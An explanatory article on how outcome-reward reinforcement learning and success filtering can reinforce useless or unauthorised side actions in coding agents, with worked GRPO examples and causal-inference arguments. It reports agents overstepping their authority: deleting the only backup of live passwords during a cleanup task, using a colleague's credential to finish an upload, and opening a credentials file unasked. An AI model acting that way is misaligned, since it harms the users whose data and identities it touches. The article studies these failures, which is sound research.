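# Side actions that accompany success: causal confusion in agents trained by reinforcement learning

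## Side actions, outcome reward and the update rule

Developers use reinforcement learning to train AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an update makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Many of those choices contributed nothing to the score. Causal confusion, which some researchers call causal misidentification, means learning to rely on something that merely correlates with the right action or with success. The concern with agents is that training might reinforce a useless action and make it a habit if the action appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones.

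Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent lists every directory in the project and reads several configuration files unrelated to the bug. It then opens the faulty file, corrects it and runs the tests. The tests pass, and the agent earns a reward.

Detours like these are common. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) cites ContextBench, a benchmark that found a wide gap between the context coding agents explore and the context they use. Exploring context that goes unused isn't always wasteful, since an agent can't know which file holds a bug before looking. But attempts are long and leave plenty of room for waste. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) mentions one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt.

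### The policy gradient

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with every observation, piece of reasoning and action in order. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action given the history so far; for a language model, these are its output probabilities. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation in these terms. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is typically zero at every step before the last. For an agent, the history also includes tool outputs. An outcome reward is a single score at the end of an attempt, with no score for individual steps. In the bug example, it is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

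Training aims to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model. The policy gradient gives the direction in which to move them:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A(s_t, a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the history at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of that action under the policy. The gradient of its logarithm is the change in the parameters that would make the action more likely in that situation. The factor in front, called the advantage or causal advantage of the action, scales this change and sets its sign. It equals the expected reward after taking the action minus the expected reward just before the choice, so it measures the action's own effect on expected reward.

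Suppose the agent fixes the bug in one attempt out of four overall, and also in one out of four when it begins by listing every directory. The causal advantage of the listing is then 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so the formula gives it no weight.

A single attempt does not reveal these expectations, so the classic REINFORCE method replaces the expected reward after the action with the reward the attempt actually earned. It then subtracts a baseline, which is the expected score. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives this update and shows that a baseline reduces its noise without biasing it. If the expected score is 0.25, a successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and a failed one has an advantage of −0.25. The directory listing receives the advantage of the attempt it was part of, whereas the exact formula gave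 it an advantage of zero.

### One group of attempts

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets its baseline from the attempts themselves. The policy makes $G$ attempts at the same task, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and attempt $i$ receives the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

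This expression does not contain $t$, so every token of the attempt gets the same advantage. Mishra and colleagues prove that this follows from giving a reward only at the end and using one baseline for the whole group. According to Yang and colleagues, GRPO and an older method, PPO, dominate current training of language models. PPO trains a second model to estimate the expected reward at each point in the attempt, so its advantages can differ from token to token. Less is public about which variants the largest AI companies use.

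Take eight attempts at the bug, of which two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

| Attempts | Reward | Advantage of every token | Begins by listing every directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1.73 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | +1.73 | no |
| 3, 4, 5 | 0 | −0.58 | yes |
| 6, 7, 8 | 0 | −0.58 | no |

In attempt 1, the update raises the probability of the directory listing, the reading of configuration files and the actual correction, all with the weight +1.73. In attempts 3 to 5, it lowers the probability of the same listing, from the same starting point, with the weight −0.58. The update therefore penalizes good steps in failed attempts, just as it reinforces bad steps in successful ones. If attempt 4 found the right file and then botched the edit, the update makes finding the right file less likely too. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh,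 Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a mathematical solution that goes wrong only in its last step. Zhang gives an example for agents, in which a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

The pushes on the listing sum to zero, up to rounding, because it occurs in one success and three failures (1.73 − 3 × 0.58). If attempt 2 had also begun with the listing, the sum would have been +1.73. In general, the sum is positive exactly when the action occurs in a larger share of the group's successes than of its failures. The update therefore depends on how an action correlates with success, regardless of whether the action caused it.

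If a model stored a separate number for each possible first action, this sum would be the entire update to the listing's number, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. In a language model, which has no such separate numbers, the sum covers only the direct part of the effect.

The uniform weight applies to every turn in an agent's trajectory, as *PBSD* (2026) shows by writing out the gradient for the multi-turn case. It covers only text that the agent produced. *RetroAgent* (2026), which trains an agent to plan chemical syntheses, masks the output of the tools. With the same masking in the bug example, the update would reinforce the command that lists directories but not the list of files it returns. It would also reinforce the agent's reasoning, including any sentence saying that it should look around the project first.

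GRPO also limits how far one update can move a token's probability (clipping), and it reweights tokens whose probability has changed since the model produced them. These corrections can make two tokens contribute unequally. *Self-Credit* (2026) points out that they still don't credit a particular turn for its effect on the outcome. When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group, regardless of how many directories it listed.

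### Karpathy's objection

The underlying difficulty is credit assignment, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as the problem of finding which actions are causally responsible for the return. For tool use, *TACO* (2026) states that outcome-based credit cannot separate a call's contribution from the correctness of the whole trajectory. Methods that score individual steps require extra computation, and in tests on small models doing mathematics, Singh and colleagues found none that beat plain GRPO for the same training time.

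Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, described this problem in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He imagined about a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem, three of which reach the right answer. In those three, he said, "every single thing you did along the way, every single token gets upweighted". A successful attempt may include several wrong turns, and the update reinforces those too. He called this "noise". He also compared the procedure to sucking supervision through a straw, because a long attempt yields only one number, which the update spreads over the entire trajectory.

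His account of the successful attempts is correct for GRPO, but the 97 failures contribute just as much to the sum. With three successes in a hundred attempts, every token of a success has an advantage of about +5.7 and every token of a failure about −0.18. A wrong alley that occurs in all hundred attempts therefore gets three large pushes up and 97 small pushes down, which cancel. One that occurs in all three successes but only half of the failures gets a large net push up.

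With only three successes, a lopsided count like that can easily be luck. If it is only luck, it is noise, which tends to average out over many groups. A steady gain would build a habit, so we need to check whether wrong turns and other useless actions gain on average. For attempts that the current policy has just produced, theory predicts no expected push on an action whose causal advantage is zero, so it is important to know where real training departs from the theory.

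### Useless and unauthorised

A side action is an action that the task did not require, such as an extra tool call or a scan of unrelated files. It may still affect success. Reading a configuration file sometimes reveals the cause of a bug, and a very long directory listing can do harm by filling up the limited amount of text a model can take in. An inert action is a side action that leaves the chance of success unchanged, given everything that came before it, so its causal advantage is zero.

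Whether a command is inert depends on the point in the trajectory at which the agent runs it. Listing every directory may be inert when the prompt already names the faulty file, but useful in a project the agent has never seen.

Overreach is any action beyond what the user authorised, whether or not it helps the task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a closely related concept, the overeager action. This is an action that the prompt does not authorise, explicitly or implicitly, and that either changes something on the system or reads from a listed sensitive location, such as the folder for login keys. The paper treats this as a problem of authorisation rather than capability, since an agent can finish its task and still do damage. Overreach is broader because it also includes unauthorised reads of harmless files.

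Whether an action is useful doesn't determine whether it is authorised. In the bug example, running the failing test before editing anything is both useful and authorised. Listing every directory is useless but authorised if the user gave the agent access to the whole project. The same is true of opening the unrelated configuration files, unless one of them holds passwords, in which case the user might reasonably object.

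Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, constructed a case in which an unauthorised action is useful. A simulated user asks a coding agent to upload its work to a shared repository. The repository rejects the agent's own credential, but a nearby file contains a valid one belonging to a named colleague. Using it lets the agent complete the task under the colleague's identity. The three models they tested used the colleague's credential in only 1% to 6% of sessions.

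Qu and colleagues use a clean-up task to show an action that is both useless and unauthorised. The user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and one is an old backup that is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Deleting the trash completes the task. Three of the four agent products in their illustration also deleted the backup, which did not help complete the task and destroyed the passwords.

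Some cases are harder to classify. *SNARE* (2026) describes agents that opened a credentials file when the user had asked only for a database migration. Reading the file was outside their authority whether or not it helped. It may well have helped, although the agents could have used the credentials through environment variables without opening the file.

An outcome reward does not depend on whether an action was permitted. If the upload succeeds, the attempt scores 1, and every action in it, including the use of the colleague's credential, receives a positive advantage. This can happen without causal confusion, because the credential did raise the chance of success and even the exact policy gradient would favour using it. Deleting the backup, like listing the directory, did not contribute to success, so an outcome reward could make such deletions more common only if training can reinforce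 actions that contribute nothing.

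## Why a side action can go together with success without causing it

The directory listing could be more common in a group's successes than in its failures for several reasons, and the update would then reinforce it. The table lists these reasons, each with a small diagram with arrows pointing from cause to effect.

| Reason | Diagram | In the bug example |
|---|---|---|
| The action helps | action → success | A configuration file that looked irrelevant contains the cause of the bug |
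| Coincidence | no arrows | The two successful attempts happen to begin with a listing |
| Way of working | action ← way of working → success | When the agent works carefully, it lists directories and also tests its correction |
| Task difficulty | action ← difficulty → success | The agent searches more widely when a bug is hard, and it fails more often on hard bugs |
| Selection | action → length ← trouble → failure, with only short attempts kept | The developer discards long attempts, and a listing adds length |

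The agent's way of working and the difficulty of the task are confounders. A confounder is a common cause of two things, and it can make them correlate even if neither causes the other. It can also hide a real effect or reverse its apparent sign.

Suppose four of eight attempts begin with the listing, two of the eight succeed, and the listing has no effect. The chance that both successful attempts begin with the listing by coincidence is 4/8 × 3/7, or about 21%, and the chance that neither does is the same. So training on about one such group in five makes the agent more likely to use the listing, one in five makes it less likely, and in the rest the effects cancel.

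Only tasks with mixed results allow a comparison between success and failure. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent made eight attempts at each of 150 tasks. It succeeded every time on 77 and never on 28, so only 45 had mixed results. On tasks built from scientific software, *ScienceIDE* (2026) found both a success and a failure within three attempts for 28% of model-task pairs.

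### Observing an action and setting it

The success rate among attempts in which the agent happened to list the directories is a conditional probability, P(success | listing). The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to write the success rate that would result if someone made the agent list the directories in every attempt, whatever it would otherwise have done. This is P(success | do(listing)). In a causal diagram, setting an action deletes the arrows that point into it and keeps those that point out. Confounders then no longer influence the action, so any remaining difference in success is the action's effect.

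Working carefully can make the two probabilities differ. Suppose an agent makes 200 attempts at one task. In half of them it works carefully, lists the directories 90% of the time and succeeds 70% of the time. In the other half it rushes, lists them 30% of the time and succeeds 30% of the time. Listing them does not affect success in either half.

Of the 120 attempts in which the agent lists the directories, 72 succeed (60%), and of the 80 in which it doesn't, 28 succeed (35%). The listing occurs in 72% of the successes but only 48% of the failures. Yet the agent would succeed in 50% of attempts whether it was made to list the directories every time or prevented from ever listing them.

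One model can have two ways of working, even though its parameters are the same in every attempt, because it samples its text at random and what it writes early on affects what it writes later. If it opens with a plan to go through the project step by step, both a listing and a final round of tests become more likely.

If the agent lists the files first, and having the listing in its history makes it work more carefully afterwards, the diagram becomes action → careful work → success. The listing then helps even if the agent never uses the list of files. We cannot tell from the success rates alone whether this is happening or whether a plan causes both the listing and the success.

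The policy gradient adjusts the probability of the listing given the history, so the success rates also don't determine what training will do. If the history already contains the careful plan, the relevant comparison is between attempts with that same plan, which in this example would succeed equally often with or without the listing.

### Task difficulty and selection

Now suppose the action does help, but the agent uses it mostly on hard tasks. The agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard tasks once each, and takes the action on 20% of the easy tasks and 80% of the hard ones.

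| | With the action | Without the action |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 18 of 20 succeed (90%) | 64 of 80 succeed (80%) |
| Hard tasks | 32 of 80 succeed (40%) | 6 of 20 succeed (30%) |
| All tasks | 50 of 100 succeed (50%) | 70 of 100 succeed (70%) |

Within each type of task, attempts with the action have a success rate ten percentage points higher than attempts without it, but in the pooled data their rate is twenty points lower. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, arises because most of the attempts with the action are on hard tasks.

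If difficulty, written $d$, is the only confounder, the effect of setting the action $a$ follows from averaging over the tasks in their actual proportions:

$$P(\text{success} \mid do(a)) = \sum_d P(d)\,P(\text{success} \mid a, d)$$

If the agent takes the action on every task, its success rate is half of 90% plus half of 40%, or 65%. If it never takes the action, the rate is 55%. So the action raises the success rate by ten percentage points.

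Task difficulty can also make an action look useful when it has no effect. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent takes the action on 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. It succeeds on 80% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, whether or not it takes the action. Across all tasks, its success rate is then 70% with the action and 40% without it.

Comparing attempts at the same task, as GRPO does by design, removes task difficulty as a confounder. The agent's way of working can still be a confounder, as in the 200 attempts above, which were all at one task. Coincidence and selection can also still make a side action go together with success.

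Selection can also make a useless action look valuable. Suppose an agent makes another 200 attempts at a single task and begins half of them with a very long listing. Half of the attempts in each group run into trouble. Attempts with trouble succeed 20% of the time and the others 80%, so both groups have an overall success rate of 50%. The developer then discards every attempt above a length limit, which removes all the attempts with both a listing and trouble, and no others. The remaining attempts with a listing succeed 80% of the time because none of them ran into trouble, while those without a listing still succeed 50% of the time.

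If the developer counted the overlong attempts as failures instead, the success rate with a listing would be 40%. The listing would then be harmful, because it used up length the agent needed.

### Length of the attempt

Researchers have compared successful and failed trajectories mostly on SWE-bench. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed attempts were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the version of the benchmark. These comparisons pooled tasks of different difficulty, so harder bugs may have led to both the extra steps and the failures.

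*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares successes and failures in 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents. Each agent combines a model with a framework, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Every agent attempted nearly all of the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers had screened. All 19 agents had longer trajectories when they failed than when they succeeded, by 14.0% to 111.9%.

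Failed attempts were longer overall, but the difference reversed when agents were compared on the same task. Across the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful attempts averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6, and the successful attempts were longer on 63% of the tasks. All 19 agents took more steps on tasks with lower solve rates, which supports the explanation that failures were longer overall because harder tasks take more steps and are failed more often.

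The reversal does not show that extra steps help, because the comparison within a task is between different agents. The agent is now a confounder, since it affects both the number of steps and success. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) shows how large its influence could be. In the same framework, Claude 3 Opus averaged 17.1 steps and solved 11.7% of its tasks, while Claude 4 averaged 64.8 steps and solved 59.0%. If we compared only these two models task by task, most of the successful runs would be long whether or not the extra steps helped.

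Frameworks also affect trajectory length directly. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that a link between short trajectories and success could come from a framework that stops early, searches efficiently or allows few steps. In Oderinwale's data, the Agentless framework averaged 13.0 steps on both solved and failed tasks, so length did not help predict success for that agent.

### Testing and reading before editing

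Thoroughness is a more plausible sign of success than length alone. Mehtiyev and Assunção measured how long each agent waited before its first edit and how much of its trajectory it spent on validation, such as running tests. Agents that edited later solved more tasks, with a rank correlation of +0.68 (+1 would mean the two rankings of agents were identical). Agents that spent more of their trajectory on validation also solved more tasks (+0.50), while those that spent more of their first ten steps on edits solved fewer (−0.78).

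These correlations are sizeable, but they are between agents. An agent's habits hardly varied with the size of the correction a task needed. Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on both simple and complex tasks, while Claude 4 Sonnet in the OpenHands framework waited until about step 9.5. Strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on validation and weak ones 12% to 19%, regardless of the task. So better agents tend to validate more, but this doesn't show that a given agent succeeds more often when it validates more.

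The model itself is a likely common cause of both validation and success, and other results in the same paper support this. Agents that shared one of the newer Claude models but used different frameworks had the same outcome on 85% to 93% of tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet also took a similar number of validation actions per attempt (18.2 and 20.0) in two frameworks with very different instructions. One exception to the correlation was an agent built on the Doubao model, which solved 78% of tasks while spending 0.1% of its steps on validation.

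Two attempts to fix a one-line bug in Django, a web framework, show how hard it is to separate thoroughness from skill. Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions. It reproduced the bug, made a single edit, checked it several times and succeeded. GPT-4 took 36 actions, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. It failed, but with that many broken edits, it might have failed even if it had run the tests.

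Comparing attempts by the same model removes differences in skill between models. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for six models on the same 500 tasks in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. Based on their counts, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76% of the tasks on which it wrote a new test file and 68% of the others. The rates were 76% and 71% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 63% and 40% for DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner. The other three models wrote test files almost always or almost never, which leaves too few attempts in one of the two groups for a useful comparison.

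DeepSeek's gap is the largest, although it corresponds to a smaller difference in how often the model wrote test files, which it did in 92.3% of its successes and 82.5% of its failures. Much of the gap probably isn't an effect of the files, since a prompt that stopped the model from writing them on 373 tasks lowered its total successes by only nine.

Running the tests more often, by contrast, was associated with failure. Across the six models, in attempts with new test files, agents ran those files an average of 6.45 times when the attempt failed and 4.82 times when it succeeded. An agent whose fix isn't working has reason to test again, so the same problem could cause both the extra runs and the failure. Each model attempted each task only once, so task difficulty may contribute to all of these differences.

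Agents can be equally successful without being equally thorough. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) examined 60 pairs of agents that used the same framework and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. In every pair, the agents differed on at least two of six measures of how they worked, such as the share of exploration or the number of tests. In a control that compared different runs of the same agent, only 6.4% of comparisons showed differences on two or more measures.

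On one task that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved in all five attempts, Opus averaged 25.4 exploring and reading actions and Sol averaged 4.6. Sol therefore solved the task without most of the reading that Opus did, but Opus may need that reading to find information that Sol can infer.

Reasoning effort is a possible common cause in the same study. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort setting of Claude Opus 4.8 from low to extra high, with the model and framework unchanged, its exploring and reading actions rose from 14.4 to 27.1 per attempt. The share of attempts in which it inspected its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. If higher effort also improves its corrections, which the study did not measure, pooling attempts from different settings would make exploration look more useful than it is.

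### How many files the agent opens

Broad reading can help because it may turn up the right file. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) tested a tool that lets agents search a project in ordinary language. With the tool, the share of relevant files that a Qwen3-Coder-30B agent read rose from 40.6% to 45.2%, but the share of its reading that was relevant fell from 93.8% to 89.1%.

Unnecessary reading is common when successful and failed attempts are counted together. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) reports that coding agents inspect 8 to 12 times more files than necessary. GRPO's effect on this reading depends on whether successful attempts contain more of it than failed attempts at the same task.

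Oderinwale's comparison of ten agents gives little sign that agents that open more files succeed more often. Claude 3.5 accessed the most files, averaging 2.41 per task against 1.66 to 1.90 for the others, but did not have a correspondingly high pass rate. For most models, opening files beyond a certain point was a sign of struggle. Browsing did make up a larger share of the actions in successful attempts, so it may accompany success even where opening many different files does not.

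Pass rates were also highest where agents edited few files, and they fell as the number rose, more steeply for older models. Oderinwale suggests that the tasks with few edited files were easier to pinpoint. Fixing a bug that spans five files also takes more edits than fixing a bug in one file, so the number of edited files partly reflects the task itself. Long runs of consecutive edits also went with lower pass rates. For Claude 3.5, the pass rate fell from 26% to 11% when an attempt included five or more edits in a row. None of these comparisons controlled for task difficulty.

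In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the comparison within a GRPO group by holding both the agent and the task fixed. They ran each of eight models four times on each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and ranked the four runs by cost, which depends mainly on how much text the model processes. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off, although the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Some extra work therefore goes with success, but beyond a fairly low level more work brings no further gain.

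The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. Bai and colleagues interpret these as signs of inefficient searching in costly failures. However, they sorted the runs by cost rather than by outcome, so this doesn't show that failed attempts contain more repetition than successful ones. If failed attempts do contain more, the repetition could be contributing to the failure, or an agent that has already made a mistake could be rereading files because it is stuck.

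## Causal confusion when a learner copies recorded behaviour

The term causal confusion comes from research on imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's behaviour from recordings and receives no reward. In the simplest form, behavioural cloning, each moment of a recording is a training example, and the model learns to predict what the expert did from what the expert saw.

The standard example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings, which show the road and a dashboard with a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network A sees the full images, while network B sees them with the dashboard masked out. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only B drives well on the road. A has learned to brake only when the light is on, although the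 light is an effect of braking. De Haan and colleagues use the term causal misidentification for cases like this, in which a cloned policy gets the causes of the expert's actions wrong. The telltale sign is that the learner performs worse when given more information.

### Why held-out recordings hide the fault

A driver who brakes usually keeps braking for a while, so in most frames that show braking, the light is already on from the moment before. In the causal diagram of de Haan and colleagues, the past state and action confound the present observation. For the brake light, the diagram is:

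light now ← road and braking a moment ago → pedestrian ahead now → braking now

No arrow leads from the light to the braking, yet the two go together in the recordings because they share a past.

Developers normally test a model on recordings held out of training. The same expert made those recordings, so the light and the braking go together there too, and a network that relies on the light scores well. Once the network drives, its own earlier actions determine whether the light is on. If it hasn't braked, the light is off, so it doesn't brake. In do-operator notation, the network has learned P(braking | light on) but needs P(braking | do(light on)). The two differ because switching the light on by hand would not make the expert brake.

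De Haan and colleagues deliberately induced the fault in five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the confounded version of each task, the learner also saw the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen. In the original version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the screen had no symbol. The networks and recordings were otherwise the same.

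All the learners reached near-zero error on held-out recordings. With more recordings, learners in the original version approached the expert's reward. Those in the confounded version either needed many more recordings to do equally well or failed completely. In Pong, the learner in the confounded version predicted held-out actions better than the learner in the original version, but it earned less reward when it played.

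De Haan and colleagues give a more realistic example, using figures from Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One network saw the car's recent path and the other did not.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
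| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied widely, but the distances differed by almost a factor of two. Predictions on held-out recordings improved, whereas ordinary overfitting would have made them worse. However, the comparison doesn't isolate which part of the history caused the harm, and Wang and colleagues did not themselves attribute the result to causal confusion.

### Finding the real causes

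De Haan and colleagues propose intervention as a remedy. If the learner observes $n$ variables, and each may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes. They train one network that can act on any of these sets, with the other variables hidden from it. They then either let the network act with different sets and fit a simple model of which variables go with high reward, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the network's actions differ most between sets.

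On MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies for tens of episodes recovered most of the lost reward and identified the correct causes. In Pong, the method kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the symbol for the previous action. Asking the expert did not work on the Atari games. The version that worked used reward from the learner's own attempts, which recordings alone cannot supply.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied the most common form of this causal confusion, in which the learner repeats the expert's previous action. Suppose a recording shows a car waiting at a red light and driving off when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the last action predicts every moment of the recording correctly except one, but on the road it would never drive off. Wen and colleagues expect the problem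 when the expert's actions correlate strongly over time and the learner can recover past actions from what it sees. They note that the experiments of de Haan and colleagues all fit this description, because the learner saw the previous action directly.

To look for copying, they trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six simulated robot tasks, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. On Hopper, for example, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. The more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the less reward it tended to earn. Some clones trained to make a robot run never got it moving.

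Their remedy needs no new attempts at the task. A second network tries to recover the previous action from the policy's internal representation, and the policy is trained to make this harder. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the policy loses only the information about the previous action that doesn't help predict the next one.

Both of Wen and colleagues' conditions could hold for a language model that learns from recordings of coding agents. The history contains every earlier command word for word, and agents often run several searches in a row, so a model might search again mainly because it has just searched. This is a conjecture, since Wen and colleagues tested only simulated robots.

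### From the expert's action to success

In these experiments, the learner is wrong about what causes the expert's action. The concern about side actions is that training may get wrong what causes success. The two can come apart completely. Suppose an expert lists every directory in 80% of its attempts, for no benefit. A learner that has understood the expert perfectly will also do so in 80% of its attempts. It copies a useless habit without being confused about anything. (A policy that trains on its own attempts can also come to rely on misleading observations, and a reward model can learn spurious features, but those are different errors again.)

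In rejection sampling fine-tuning, a developer selects recordings by their outcome. The developer runs an agent on many tasks, discards the failed attempts, and trains a model to imitate the successful ones. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, call this a standard method for training language-model agents and point out that it treats every action in a successful trajectory as equally valid. If the recordings come from a stronger model, the procedure is a form of distillation, with the stronger model as teacher and the trained one as student.

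Now suppose the recordings come from two agents, each with 100 attempts at the same tasks. The strong agent succeeds 90% of the time and takes a certain side action in 80% of its attempts. The weak agent succeeds 30% of the time and takes the action in 20% of its attempts. The action has no effect on whether either agent succeeds.

| | With the action | Without the action |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 72 of 80 succeed (90%) | 18 of 20 succeed (90%) |
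| Weak agent | 6 of 20 succeed (30%) | 24 of 80 succeed (30%) |
| Both agents | 78 of 100 succeed (78%) | 42 of 100 succeed (42%) |

The action occurs in 50% of all attempts but in 65% of the successes (78 of 120). A learner that trains on the successes and cannot tell the agents apart will therefore take the action 65% of the time. Filtering for success made a useless action more common because it kept more of the strong agent's attempts.

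The size of the increase depends on how the agents differ. If $p$ is an agent's success rate, $q$ is how often it takes the action, and $\bar p$ is the average success rate, then for an action that is inert for every agent

$$\text{rate among successes} - \text{rate among all attempts} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p, q)}{\bar p}$$

where the covariance is taken across agents, weighted by their number of attempts. In the example it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and 0.09 / 0.6 gives the 15 percentage points. If the agents are equally successful or take the action equally often, the filter has no such effect. If the weak agent is the one with the habit, the filter makes the action rarer.

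Keeping only successful attempts can make a habit slightly or much more common, depending on the mixture. *Marathoner* (2026) ran the model Kimi K3 on 53,000 tasks in three frameworks (Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw) and fine-tuned another model on the 40,820 trajectories that passed all tests. Of these, 14,159 came from Claude Code, 13,583 from Codex and 13,078 from OpenClaw. Even a habit that occurred in every Claude Code attempt and never in the others would rise only from 33.3% of attempts to 34.7% of successful ones. The increase could be much larger in a pool of different models. In Oderinwale's data, Claude 4 solved about five times as many of its tasks as Claude 3 Opus did. In an equal mix of their attempts, a habit that Claude 4 always showed and Claude 3 Opus never did would rise from 50% to about 83%.

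### Filtering one policy's own attempts

With a single policy, the calculation comes out differently. If only the strong agent had made the recordings, the action would occur in 72 of its 90 successes, which is the same 80% as before. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses this case in general. He shows that imitating a policy's successful attempts amounts to asking how the policy acts given that it will succeed. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, write out the resulting update, which follows from Bayes' rule:

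$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

As before, $s$ is the history and $a$ the action. For an inert action the fraction equals 1, so the action keeps its probability.

The two-agent example follows the same formula. If the history doesn't reveal which agent is acting, the success rate is 78% with the action and 60% on average. The ratio is 1.3, so filtering raises the action's frequency from 50% to 65%. But the 78% doesn't measure the effect of the action alone, because it also reflects which agent tends to take it. Russo remarks that when recordings come from a mixture of policies, the state must contain the full history. That is enough only if the history reveals everything that influenced the choice. If each recording began with the agent's name, the learner would take the action 80% of the time under one name and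 20% under the other, with or without the filter.

A language model's own attempts come close to meeting this condition, because the history includes everything the model has written so far. Consider again the agent that works carefully in half of its attempts and rushes in the other half, and suppose it starts each attempt with a written plan that shows which it will do. The filter doesn't change how often the agent lists the directories after each kind of plan. But it raises the share of careful plans, which are useful, from 50% to 70%. Because listing is more common after careful plans, its overall rate rises from 60% to 72%. If the developer deleted the plans before training, the learner could connect the listing only with the task, and would list the directories 72% of the time whether it was about to work carefully or rush.

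Repeating the procedure can even remove a useless action. Brun and Sun prove that, under mild conditions, repeated rounds approach the best policy that uses only actions the original policy sometimes took. Suppose three actions have success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, and the policy picks each a third of the time. The middle action's success rate equals the policy's average, so the first round doesn't change how often the policy picks it. But the first round raises the average to about 55%, so the second makes the middle action less likely.

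Progress can be very slow. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and one round starting from an even split raises the overall success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. His guarantee that a round never lowers the success rate applies only to exact imitation of one policy's successes. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that the guarantee does not hold for a related family of methods, which label each attempt with whatever outcome it reached and then imitate it as an example of reaching that outcome.

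### Luck and hidden knowledge

Some learners, such as the Decision Transformer, receive a desired reward as an input and choose the action that went with that reward in the recordings. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how they can copy actions that succeeded only by luck. In its example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while two others are gambles. The recorded policy picks each action a third of the time. Among the attempts that got a reward of 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took a gamble whose average reward is −2.5. A learner given 1 as its desired reward will copy this split and get about −0.17 on average, however many recordings it is trained on.

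This doesn't contradict Russo's guarantee. If success means earning 1, the figures imply that the success rate rises from 50% to 83%. The filter removes the attempts that lost heavily, and with them the information about how large the losses were. Luck alone also doesn't favour an inert action, because lucky breaks at the same point in an attempt are equally common with and without it. The danger for agents comes from actions that sometimes lead to a pass and at other times do damage that the pass-or-fail score leaves out.

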